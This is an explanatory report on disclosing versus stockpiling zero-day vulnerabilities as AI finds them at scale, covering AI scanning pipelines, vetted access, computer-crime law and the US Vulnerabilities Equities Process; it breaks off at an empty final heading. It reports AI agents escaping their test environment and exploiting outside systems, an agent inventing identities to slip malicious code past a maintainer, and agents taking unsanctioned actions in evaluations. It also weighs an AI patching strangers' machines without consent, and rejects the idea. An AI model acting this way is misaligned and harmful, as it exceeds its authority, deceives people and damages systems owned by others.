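# Disclosing or stockpiling zero-day vulnerabilities when AI finds them at scale

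## Zero-day vulnerabilities and the AI systems that find them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to prepare. Whoever discovers a zero-day can report it so that the maker can fix it, or keep it secret for later use. A collection of flaws kept secret in this way is called a stockpile. Intelligence agencies, criminals and security researchers have faced this choice for decades, and laws and customs have developed around it. In 2026 AI systems began to find zero-days by the thousand, and those customs were not designed for that scale.

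### The life of a flaw

In an invented example, a volunteer writes a small library for opening image files in 2012 and publishes it as open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. One line of the code accepts the picture size stated in the file without checking it, so a malformed picture can corrupt the memory of whatever program opens it. Nobody notices, and a phone maker, a webmail company and a manufacturer of hospital scanners build the library, including the flaw, into their products.

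In 2026 someone finds the faulty line of code. Many suspected flaws turn out not to be real, so the finder validates this one by making a picture that causes the program to fail. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a flaw, for instance to read a victim's mail. In coordinated disclosure, a finder who wants the flaw repaired reports it privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software (called a vendor if it is a company), and withholds the details from the public until a fix is out or a set deadline has passed. The maintainer first checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is (triage), then writes, tests and releases a patch, a change that removes the flaw. The flaw also receives a CVE record, an entry in the international public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

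From that day the vulnerability is an n-day, meaning it is publicly known, usually has a fix available, and is still present on every system whose owner has not updated. The phone maker may send out the new version within a week. The hospital has to wait for the scanner's manufacturer to adopt the patched library, then take the scanner out of use to install the update. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is called the patch gap. Some old machines are never patched because nobody makes updates for them anymore.

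A zero-day is worth more to an attacker than an n-day because it works on every machine that runs the software, including fully updated ones. States have long found or bought zero-days to use against well-defended targets, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. N-days nevertheless cause a large share of the harm. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls them in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, since anyone can study a patch to learn where the mistake was. A zero-day loses most of its value once somebody else finds and reports the same flaw, and the holder may learn of this only when the patch comes out.

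### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to selected organisations instead of the public. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the company's tests had found thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity, as well as zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

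The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where mistakes might be, ran the program to test its guesses, and returned either a bug report with a demonstration or a statement that it had found nothing. To keep many copies of the model from finding the same bug, the researchers had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, then set a separate copy to work on each file, starting with the highest-rated. A final copy reread the reports and filtered out flaws that were real but trivial. Professional human reviewers then checked the most severe reports before they went to maintainers.

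One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another result was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had executed the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

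The larger improvement over earlier models was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla later patched, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so any developer who pursues those improvements should expect to get it too.

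These results came from a developer testing its own product, and Anthropic withheld most of the details because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. The tests also concentrated on memory-handling errors, which a standard tool can distinguish from false alarms almost perfectly. No such check exists for errors in a program's logic. Outside reviewers have since assessed a larger sample, and their results supported the model's ability to identify real flaws more than its severity ratings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026 reported that six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% kept a high or critical rating. The April post had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases.

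### Who got access

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch of Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Members could scan their own code and open-source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, and stage attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and $125 per million output tokens.

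Several organisations with an obvious interest were missing. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the US agency that helps to defend banks, power plants and other infrastructure, had no access to Mythos two weeks after the launch, although some other agencies did. IAPS observed that the group appeared to leave out the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, and that outsiders could not tell how much of the money reached open-source maintainers. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* was more optimistic, saying that maintainers had always had to manage without the security tools of rich organisations and that the project would give them some of those tools.

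On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. CPO Magazine reported that the new group included ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, after weeks of complaints that Europe was falling behind. By then, members could also share their findings with outsiders such as regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*.

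Access could also end suddenly. Later in June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for everyone within hours. Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source* concluded that one country should not control the means of defending software that the whole world uses. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, the successor model, for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

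Anthropic has since loosened the terms. In August it began offering Mythos 5 through security tools that return only a finding or a suggested patch, so the customer never instructs the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that most of the danger comes from a user who can steer the model. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into a verification programme with three levels of access. As of November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the latest version. The public gets the same underlying model under the name Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

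OpenAI also vets the defenders who may use its strongest cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Since June it has let security companies build a model into products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports more than 35 such products and services. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review the AI's findings and help open-source maintainers fix them. Google's Big Sleep agent finds flaws, and its CodeMender agent writes patches. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, expects its patch releases to keep growing for some time.

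### Finding, validating and patching

In *SoK*, a review led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rated how much of this work AI can do without people. They rated discovering, validating and patching flaws separately, and treated checking patches as a task of its own. They borrowed their scale from the levels of driving automation. At A0 the system contributes nothing. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target without human help, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods. A level counts only if most of the system's results hold up, which earns the rating "capable". The rating "expert" means that they hold up about as often as a human expert's.

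The ratings below, from Lbath and colleagues, describe the position on 7 November 2026.

| Task | Systems for vetted partners | Systems open to anyone | Open-weight models | Evidence for the closed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering flaws | A4, expert, even in code that experts had audited for years | A4, expert | A4, expert | Independent confirmation |
| Validating flaws | A4, expert, even in code that experts had audited for years | A4, expert | A4, expert | Independent confirmation |
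| Patching | A4, expert | A4, capable | A4, capable (inferred) | Reports with checkable details |
| Checking patches | A4, expert | A4, capable | A3, capable | Mostly the developers' own reports |

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, have quickly followed restricted models. The open-weight GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after the restricted Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, versus 14% for Mythos Preview.

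Patching has the thinnest evidence of the three main tasks, and the checking of patches is its least measured part. The expert rating is based on OpenAI's Defense Factory, an automated pipeline in which engineers later withdrew 0.53% of the fixes. The withdrawal rate is a weak test of whether flaws are gone, because engineers withdraw a patch when they notice a problem with it, and a patch that removes only part of a flaw may cause none. An older study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not completely removed the vulnerability. After such a fix, the maintainer considers the matter closed, but someone who stockpiles vulnerabilities may still have a working exploit.

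AI agents did most of the review's reading and scoring, across more than 53,000 sources. Two of its authors scored 16 of the ratings themselves and at first agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only 10. They then made their scoring rules more precise, had the agents rescore everything, and agreed on 15 of 16. The broad order of the tasks is probably sound, but single ratings could be off by a level.

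The authors also record one case at A5. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI found and exploited unknown flaws in outside companies' systems over days to weeks, without human direction. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was one of the targets, confirmed the events, as did METR, which evaluates AI systems.

### The hope of finding the flaws first

If AI can find most of the flaws in important software, a lawful AI that searches first might leave few for a rogue AI to exploit. A lawful AI, one whose actions and operators stay within the law and accepted disclosure norms, would report the flaws it found, and maintainers would patch them. A rogue AI, one that pursues its own aims outside human control, would then find little in the same code, and any flaws it had already hoarded would become unusable as maintainers patched them.

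The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the general form of this idea in 2019, before these models existed. His strategy-stealing assumption holds that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes prove that the opponent has no winning strategy because the player could have used it first. If humans and the AIs they can trust hold 99% of the world's resources and a rogue AI holds 1%, the humans can in effect carry out the rogue AI's plan 99 times over.

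Christiano's argument concerns influence in general, and applying it to software flaws takes an extra step. The rogue plans to search for flaws, keep the ones it finds and use them. Lawful defenders can run the same search with more computers and often with better access to the code. They cannot lawfully keep and use the flaws, so they have to report and repair them instead, and nothing in the argument guarantees that this works as fast.

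*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, prompted a more concrete debate. In its darker ending, the leading AI deceives its makers, gains control and kills almost everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Computer security was one of his main examples. He wrote that many professionals think the best anyone can do is patch quickly and keep their own stockpile of vulnerabilities to deter attackers. Buterin expects defence to have a strong advantage in the long run. If good bug-finding agents are available to everyone, developers will run them on every new version and fix the bugs before release, leaving attackers nothing to find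 in the code that matters most. He accepted that some bugs would survive because people's intentions are hard to specify, and others because they are in components where security matters little. He also conceded that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug finder would find a great many bugs.

Part of his evidence, a trend line of falling bug rates that he drew from an AI-written survey, is weak, and he acknowledged that he is more optimistic than most security experts. His argument is strongest for code that hasn't been released yet. It applies less to the decades of software already running in hospitals and power stations, where someone stockpiling vulnerabilities would look for them.

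Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, granted that a friendly AI could prepare countermeasures fast enough to foil any particular plan, but doubted that one would be close enough behind the leader to do so. He wrote that a six-month lag is probably too long, and that he would feel better if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. Tom Davidson replied in the same discussion that six months seems tolerable, because taking over and building physical infrastructure would both take years.

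Much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the more capable models, and companies now say that defenders are ahead. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* names two advantages of defenders: they can use frontier models before comparable open-weight models reach attackers, and they can give their agents direct access to their own code. Anthropic likewise described Glasswing as a window of time for defenders. Both companies sell the models they recommend, but the head start is real. Lbath and colleagues put it at about eight months on security benchmarks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put GLM 5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. This head start protects against outsiders who depend on open-weight models. It gives no protection against a rogue frontier model inside a leading company, which is where the agents that attacked Hugging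 Face were running.

The hope also depends on the supply of flaws running out. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of this so far in the code whose age they could establish. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, but warn that attackers could have it in the meantime.

The main worry about pre-emption is the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. A rogue AI can keep or use a flaw without anyone's agreement, but a lawful AI's discovery protects a machine only after a reviewer has confirmed the flaw, a maintainer has accepted a patch and the machine's owner has installed it. Most of these people have other work to do. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that the speed of finding flaws had once limited progress, but that the limit was now the speed of verifying, disclosing and patching them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. A patch has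 to reach each machine before an attacker does, and faster searching speeds up only the first step while adding to the backlog of flaws awaiting repair. While thousands of confirmed flaws remain unpatched, the companies that found them hold a list that would be as useful to a thief as any stockpile.

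## What a lawful AI may do with a flaw and what a rogue AI could do

The law leaves a lawful AI's operator with fewer choices than a rogue AI has. An AI is not a legal person, so the limits apply to the people and companies that run it.

| Action | What a lawful AI's operator may do | What a rogue AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Study source code | Read open-source code freely; contracts and copyright limit work on some commercial software | Read the same code, and stolen code as well |
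| Test a live system | Test with the owner's permission | Test any system it can reach |
| Tell the maintainer | Report as many flaws as it finds | Report some flaws to gain trust and keep the rest |
| Publish | Publish, by custom after a fix or a deadline | Publish early, so that many attackers strike at once |
| Write a patch | Write one and offer it to the maintainer | Offer a patch that hides a new flaw |
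| Install the patch on someone else's machine | Install it with the owner's consent | Install it to shut rival attackers out |
| Keep the flaw | Usually legal for a private finder, though against disclosure norms | Keep it for as long as it works |
| Use the flaw | Use it on its own systems or those of a consenting client | Use it against anyone |

### Studying code

An open-source licence lets anyone read the code, run the program on their own computer and attack it there, as Anthropic did in its tests in sealed containers. Outsiders cannot observe such work, so nobody knows how many flaws another party has found.

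Commercial software is harder to study legally. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) lists contract, copyright and computer-crime law among the risks. A licence may forbid the user to take the program apart. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Without an exemption, the owner of a car or a medical device could break the law by examining the code inside it.

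The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time. The current one for good-faith security research runs until October 2027. It covers devices the researcher acquired lawfully and systems whose owner agrees to the work, but it does not protect against claims under other laws. In September 2026 four petitioners were asking for its renewal, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of researchers. Nobody had filed an objection, and disclose.io expected the renewal to go through.

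### Testing live systems

Some flaws can be found only by testing a running system, such as a web service whose code is private. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 governs such testing. The act makes it a crime to obtain information from practically any internet-connected computer by accessing it without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. Authorisation comes from whoever is responsible for the computer, often through a published policy that tells outsiders which systems they may test and how. US federal agencies have had to publish such policies since 2020.

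The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to use that part of the computer system, whatever his reason. By the same logic, a good motive does not authorise an intruder to enter a system that is closed to them.

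Under a Justice Department policy of May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline to charge people for good-faith security research. The department defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owners does not qualify. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still bring charges and owners can still sue. A later administration could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

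In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled for the first time on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can act for its user on Amazon's site. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing the site and the agent is a tool. The court limited this reasoning to the CFAA and a similar Californian law. The ruling suggests that a person who sends an agent into a hospital's network without permission is responsible for the intrusion. It gives much less guidance on an agent that picks a target nobody gave it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face and other systems in July 2026 had used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, as Lbath and colleagues note.

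Britain is stricter. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised (Raywood, 2019, *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums*). The researcher's motive is no defence. The government promised a statutory defence for researchers in December 2025 and announced a reform in May 2026. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the plan, who say the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, so they could not confirm that it was real, and owners often ignore reports without that proof. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, about 300 people at present. They would have to carry out the tests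 personally, and the government has not addressed whether an AI agent's work would count.

The reform had not become law by early September 2026. A House of Lords committee had a much weaker clause to consider, which would require ministers to report within a year on whether researchers need a defence. The committee had not reached the clause after two sittings.

Other European countries are trying different conditions. Portugal protects researchers who act only to find flaws, report them immediately and avoid harmful methods, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). They must also delete any data they obtained within ten days of the repair. Latvia's draft law would let outsiders probe essential services, but two of its three conditions depend on what happens to the system, so even a careful researcher would lose protection if a fragile server failed. An AI that runs thousands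 of tests is likely to encounter at least one such failure, so Latvia's rule would hinder automated research more than a single person's work.

### Reporting, publishing and writing patches

Reporting a flaw is normally legal, but a report can reveal that the finder tested a system without permission. Publishing the details is riskier, especially if they include working exploit code. US law protects much technical publication as speech, but it doesn't protect knowingly helping a criminal. Custom, more than law, makes finders wait for a fix or a deadline before they publish.

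Anyone may write a patch for open-source software and offer it to the maintainer, who decides whether to trust it. A rogue AI could exploit that trust. In July 2026, during cyber evaluations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent researched the maintainers of a public project, invented identities and tried to get a real maintainer to approve malicious code. It used one of the false accounts to vouch for its own contribution. The attempt failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. Agents took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of the 122 runs. Incidents like this give maintainers a reason to distrust all AI-written patches, and extra checks delay genuine repairs.

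### Keeping or using a flaw

A private finder in the United States generally has no legal duty to report a flaw. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. A flaw that its finder keeps secret and never uses does not trigger this duty. A lawful AI's obligation to report therefore comes mostly from disclosure norms, contracts and its developer's own policies. A company that abandoned those policies and kept its findings would often break no law.

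Selling flaws is also legal in many cases, subject to export controls and laws against helping criminals. British law makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool believing that someone will probably use it to commit a computer crime.

Using the flaw on someone else's system without authority is a crime almost everywhere. Intelligence agencies and police can use it under their legal powers, and a company can use it to test a client that has agreed. A rogue AI could ignore these laws. Prosecutors could charge any human accomplices and seize servers, but the threat of prison would not obviously deter the AI.

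### Safeguards that also slow defenders

AI developers add their own restrictions to those in the law. A hospital's security team may ask a model for an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real, and a thief may ask for the same thing in nearly the same words. Safeguards on public models tend to block both. *Policy Pulse* reported that in August 2026, OpenAI's model with standard safeguards completed 1.5% of advanced cybersecurity requests. The figure was only 2% for customers in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only in a more strictly vetted tier called Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

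Vetted-access programmes try to tell defenders from attackers by checking who is asking. OpenAI asks for proof of identity and legal attestations. Since September it has also required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone won't give access. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to trusted defenders through its Fairwind Program, and says it works with more than 650 partners. Neither company had published its admission criteria by early September. *Policy Pulse* argued that this kind of vetting shuts out independent researchers, small operators and volunteer maintainers, who do much of the work of finding and fixing flaws.

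Bruce Schneier and David Lie make a related complaint in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that Anthropic, a private company, decides which parts of the world's infrastructure get defended first, and the people who depend on the rest have no say. They want funded access for academic researchers, and access for specialists in areas such as medical devices and industrial controls. They argue that the model may do poorly in those areas on its own but well when used by an attacker who knows the field. Their argument about expertise is persuasive, but they do not discuss the main risk of wider access, which is that each additional user could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

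None of these restrictions would stop a rogue AI that controlled a copy of its own model. They also do little against someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model.

### Why uninvited repair is normally illegal

Suppose a lawful AI discovers that a hospital's server still runs the flawed image library from the earlier example, even though a patch exists. To install the patch from outside, the AI would have to enter the server, perhaps through the flaw itself, and read enough to learn which version is running. Under the CFAA, this already counts as obtaining information through unauthorised access.

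Anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby causes damage and loss commits a second offence, even if they meant no damage. Damage includes making a system unavailable, so a forced restart during a scan could qualify. The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research mentions correcting flaws, but an operator who relied on that to alter thousands of strangers' machines would be taking a large risk. The hospital could sue in any case. In Britain, the basic offence covers unauthorised access, and a more serious one covers unauthorised acts that recklessly impair a computer.

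Owners who turn on automatic updates consent in advance to the maker changing their software, so Apple or Google can lawfully repair a great many phones within days. The ban on uninvited repair matters most for machines without this consent, such as hospital servers, factory controllers and old home routers.

In 2003, somebody tried to repair computers on a large scale without their owners' permission. That August, a worm called Blaster, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. About a week later, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia. It entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It then searched for more machines to repair. Its author programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

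Welchia's search for new machines flooded networks with traffic. It disrupted the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps and interfered with check-in at Air Canada. In September it shut down the State Department's system for screening visa applicants for several hours. Most of this harm came from the way the worm spread, and a modern AI could spread a repair with less traffic. But it would still change machines it had never tested, in organisations whose staff did not know it was there.

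### Clean-ups with legal authority

US law allows investigators to alter strangers' computers with a court's permission. Since 2016 a single judge has been able to authorise a remote search of computers in five or more judicial districts if an attacker has damaged them. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's approval to remove back doors that attackers had left on hundreds of US email servers running Microsoft Exchange. Agents copied each back door as evidence, then deleted it. They did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software, and they notified many of the owners only afterwards.

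The FBI has repeated the method several times. In 2022 and 2024 it cleared firewalls and routers of malware used by Russian military intelligence and changed settings to block the attackers' remote control. An operation announced in January 2024 removed a Chinese state-backed group from hundreds of old home and office routers, but restarting a router undid the protective changes. A year later the Justice Department announced that it had deleted a Chinese spying program from more than 4,000 computers in the United States. In November 2026 US authorities removed malware from more than 100 servers and seized domain names that criminals used to control it, according to dpa-AFX's *Gootloader Malware That Infected Over 25000 Systems Worldwide Dismantled* (2026). The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation helped internet providers find and warn the victims.

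In these operations the FBI mostly removed the intruder's program and left the underlying flaw in place, so another attacker might be able to exploit it. The 2016 rule applies only to computers that somebody has already damaged, so the FBI cannot use it to patch a vulnerable computer before an attack.

Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025. It lets police, and in the gravest cases the Self-Defense Forces, enter a server that attackers are using and disable it before the attack causes serious damage. An independent commission must normally approve the operation first. The server may belong to an innocent company, but officials do not need that company's consent. The law also lets the government analyse some communications data to find such servers, and its provisions take effect in stages up to 2027. It concerns machines that attackers control, and gives nobody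 a general power to patch vulnerable ones.

### Whether an aligned AI should break the rules

Some readers may feel that an aligned AI, one whose aims match those of the people it serves, should repair other people's machines without permission if a rogue AI is about to attack them. The aligned AI might have good evidence that a rogue holds working exploits for water systems and hospitals and will use them within days. Lawful repair would take months, but the aligned AI could enter the machines and patch them overnight. An attack could kill people, while a successful repair might only require a restart. Most people would forgive a neighbour who broke a window to put out a fire. The machines would also be broken into either way, and their owners might well prefer an intruder that repairs them.

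This reasoning is hard to fault if every part of the story is true, but an AI would rarely be able to know that. Unless the AI knew which flaws the rogue had, it could patch only the ones it had found itself, and the rogue's other exploits would keep working. Breaking in also saves time only on installing the patch. Somebody still has to write a correct one, and an AI in a hurry might install a patch that no maintainer had reviewed.

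If an AI released a thousand different patches, about five would be bad, based on how often patches from OpenAI's automated pipeline are withdrawn, and each bad patch could reach every machine that ran the affected program. Engineers at a company can quickly withdraw a bad fix to their own code, but a hospital that did not know about the change would first have to work out why its equipment had stopped.

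Consent matters partly because the owner often knows things that the AI does not, for example that a scanner has safety approval only for its current software, or that a surgeon needs to use it at six in the morning. Owners also have a right to decide what happens to their property, and a good outcome does not remove that right.

The hospital's staff could not tell the helpful AI from an attacker, because both would arrive uninvited through a flaw and change the software. Criminals sometimes patch the machines they take over to keep rivals out, so even a real repair would not prove good intentions. A responsible security team would treat the event as a break-in and might shut the whole network down. If the AI's developers allow it to break into computers whenever it judges the stakes to be high enough, they lose one of the clearest signs that a model has gone rogue. Maintainers and owners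 who had given the developers' AI access to their systems might withdraw that access, which would slow lawful patching.

The danger grows when many AIs can each make this decision alone. If 20 operators each run a capable model, and each model independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a mass repair is justified, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Philosophers call this problem, in which the most overconfident actor decides for everybody, the unilateralist's curse.

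People who commit a crime to prevent a greater and imminent harm can plead necessity, but the defence generally fails if they had a lawful alternative. In 2001 the US Supreme Court doubted whether it applies to federal crimes at all unless Congress has provided for it. An AI with convincing evidence of an attack would usually have lawful alternatives. It could give the evidence to its operators, who could warn the owners, ask the maintainer for an emergency update and call the FBI. These steps might be too slow in the worst case, but it would be better to make them faster than to let a model decide when the law no longer applies, since a model with bad aims or bad judgement would also claim that breaking the law was necessary.

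### Wider legal authority

Governments could instead give trusted defenders more legal power. The White House's presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), issued in August, takes a step in this direction by letting vetted US companies spy on and disrupt the computer systems of foreign criminal groups under government supervision. A company may act only after two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, have reviewed the operation and approved it in writing. They cannot approve operations likely to cause death or serious injury. The departments can require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that strays beyond its approved targets, for instance into a computer in the United States, must stop at once and report the mistake.

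The programme is for attacking criminals and does not authorise companies to repair a US hospital's server. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded, in an analysis summarised by *Policy Pulse*, that the memorandum appears to protect participating companies from federal prosecution but not from civil lawsuits by innocent third parties. A later president could revoke the memorandum, which does not change the CFAA. It also lacks details on which its success will depend, according to CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026).

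Its controls would still suit a narrow power to repair flaws. A court or agency could authorise an operator to repair one named flaw, using a patch the maintainer had approved, on machines whose owners had ignored repeated warnings. The operator would notify every owner, let them refuse, try the patch on a small group first, and pay for any damage. AI agents could do the technical work. The FBI already plans to use them under human review and legal controls, according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026), a summary of the bureau's September 2026 strategy.

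Officials could misuse such a power to enter private computers, and a criminal or a rogue AI could pose as an authorised repairer. Approval would also take time, especially if officials had to examine thousands of flaws one by one. Even a fast system would shorten only the wait for installation, because an operator could not apply until someone had found the flaw and the maintainer had approved a patch.

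## How the US government decides whether to disclose or keep a flaw

Governments are the main parties that may lawfully keep a flaw and use it on other people's systems. US officials decide whether to do so through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also protects sensitive government networks, may want a flaw for an operation, while the Treasury may worry about banks that run the same software. Anyone else who finds a flaw the government has kept, including a rogue AI, can exploit it too, and a thief can steal the whole collection.

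### From one director's decision to a shared process

American agencies have used software flaws for offence since at least the 1990s, according to OODA Loop, a security-analysis site. For years the NSA's director alone decided which ones to keep. During the Cold War, keeping a flaw secret rarely put Americans at risk, because the Soviet Union used its own communications technology. Once most of the world ran the same operating systems, a flaw that let the NSA into a foreign ministry might also let someone else into an American hospital. In February 2010 the government adopted a classified procedure that gave other agencies a role in the decision.

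The public heard of this decision process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Anyone could send a server a short message labeled as a long one, and the server would pad its reply with up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys. Researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of it for about two years. The agency and the White House denied this, but outsiders could not verify the denial.

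Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, described in a blog post how officials decided whether to disclose a flaw. In a passage quoted by The Christian Science Monitor's *How Washington evaluates software vulnerabilities*, he wrote that disclosure could make the country lose intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack. He also wrote that building a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws while leaving Americans unprotected would not serve national security. His list of questions for officials included how much the internet's core systems relied on the software, whether the government would notice someone else using the flaw, and whether an agency could use it for a short time and then disclose it.

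### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some staff had thought it dangerous enough to discuss telling Microsoft about the flaw. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the group published EternalBlue.

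On 12 May, attackers whom the US and British governments later identified as North Korean released WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom. It used EternalBlue to reach more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, followed in June. The security company Flashpoint (2017) noted that both spread through a Windows vulnerability.

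WannaCry struck two months after the patch came out, so it hit machines that nobody had updated. If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, many of those machines, though probably not all, would have had the fix by 2017. The episode therefore supports the criticisms that the agency held a very dangerous flaw for too long and that its late disclosure could not protect owners who were slow to patch.

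Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017), published the same month as the attack, noted that no law or executive order established the process, so agencies had no legal duty to submit the flaws they found. Senators introduced a bill to write the process into law, but Congress did not pass it. In November the White House published a new charter. Dark Reading (2017) linked the charter to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak, while The Washington Times (2017) linked it to wider concern about hoarded exploits. Experts had worried that the older version gave defence too little weight, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, thought the administration had listened to them.

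### The charter, step by step

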